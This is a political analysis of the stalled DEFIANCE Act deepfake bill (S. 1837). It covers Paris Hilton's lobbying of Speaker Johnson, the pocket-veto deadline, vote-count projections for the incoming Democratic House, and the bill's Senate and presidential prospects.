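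She also met Johnson in his office that day. On her way out she said the meeting had gone very well, according to TMZ's *Paris Hilton Meets with House Speaker Mike Johnson* (2026), which did not include a comment from him. It is hard to infer much from her remark, because visitors rarely say a meeting with the Speaker went badly, especially when they still need his help, and Johnson had been telling people since January that he liked the bill.

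The campaign brought the bill back into the national news. Landers (2026) covered it for PBS the next day in *Paris Hilton pushes for law against deepfakes*. According to Semblen, OpenAI told CNBC that the bill was smart legislation and that the House should pass it. But on 2 December, 15 days after the meeting, S. 1837 was still at the desk. The House had met and voted in the meantime, so Johnson had at least one opportunity to schedule it.

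In July he could say that he was unsure where the bill was. That innocent explanation became much harder to accept by the evening of 17 November, because Hilton, a well-known campaigner, had discussed the bill with him in person while its House sponsor was outside asking for a vote.

### What happens in January 2027

Both bills will lapse on 3 January if S. 1837 has not passed by then, but in practice supporters have slightly less time. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it. If he does neither, it normally becomes law, but it fails if Congress has adjourned and he can't return it. So Trump could block the DEFIANCE Act by doing nothing if it reached him after about 22 December.

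Democrats will then control both chambers. NBC News estimated their House majority at 83 seats, according to Raw Story's *'Oh my God!' AOC astounded as GOP signals it's learned nothing* (2026). If that means 83 more seats than the Republicans, the new House will have 259 Democrats and 176 Republicans:

| If all members vote | Current House | Next House, on NBC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 214 | 259 |
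| Needed for a majority | 217 | 218 |
| Other votes needed for a majority | 3 | None |
| Needed for two-thirds | 289 | 290 |
| Other votes needed for two-thirds | 75 | 31 |

These figures assume that every Democrat supports the bill. With a simple majority, about 40 Democrats could vote against it and it would still pass without any Republican votes.

The people who control the schedule will also be more sympathetic. A Democrat will be Speaker, and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee and a cosponsor of H.R. 3562, is the obvious candidate to replace Jordan as chair. If he does, the bill could get a hearing and a committee vote early in the year. It might not need either, since leaders could again use suspension of the rules.

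The bill's prospects in the Senate are less certain than its two easy passages there suggest. The Senate will have to pass it again without either of the senators who led it. Graham is dead, and Durbin is not seeking re-election and leaves in January. Josh Hawley, who backed the bill from the start, could lead it for the Republicans. But someone will still have to clear it with every senator's office, and a single objection could stall it again.

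Trump would also have to accept the bill. He signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the first lady's interest in the subject would make a veto awkward. But if he wanted to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory, a veto would be a stronger way to do it than any Johnson had. Overriding it would take two-thirds of both chambers. The House might manage that, but senators have never cast a recorded vote on the bill, so it is unknown whether enough of them would defy Trump.

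Before the November election, Republican leaders who wanted to deny Ocasio-Cortez credit could block the bill for as long as they kept their majority. Now a delay may only let Democrats pass it in 2027, which would give her the success closer to the presidential primaries. If the House passed S. 1837 in December, Johnson could present it as a bipartisan achievement of his House and share the credit with Lee.

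Ocasio-Cortez also cannot assume that a Democratic majority will act at once. She says leaders of her own party have also stopped bills because her name was on them. They will have a long list of priorities after two years out of power, and some may still resent the primary challenges that her allies won. But they will have much less reason than Johnson to fear giving a prominent Democrat credit for a popular law, and they will find it harder to blame a committee that their own party runs.
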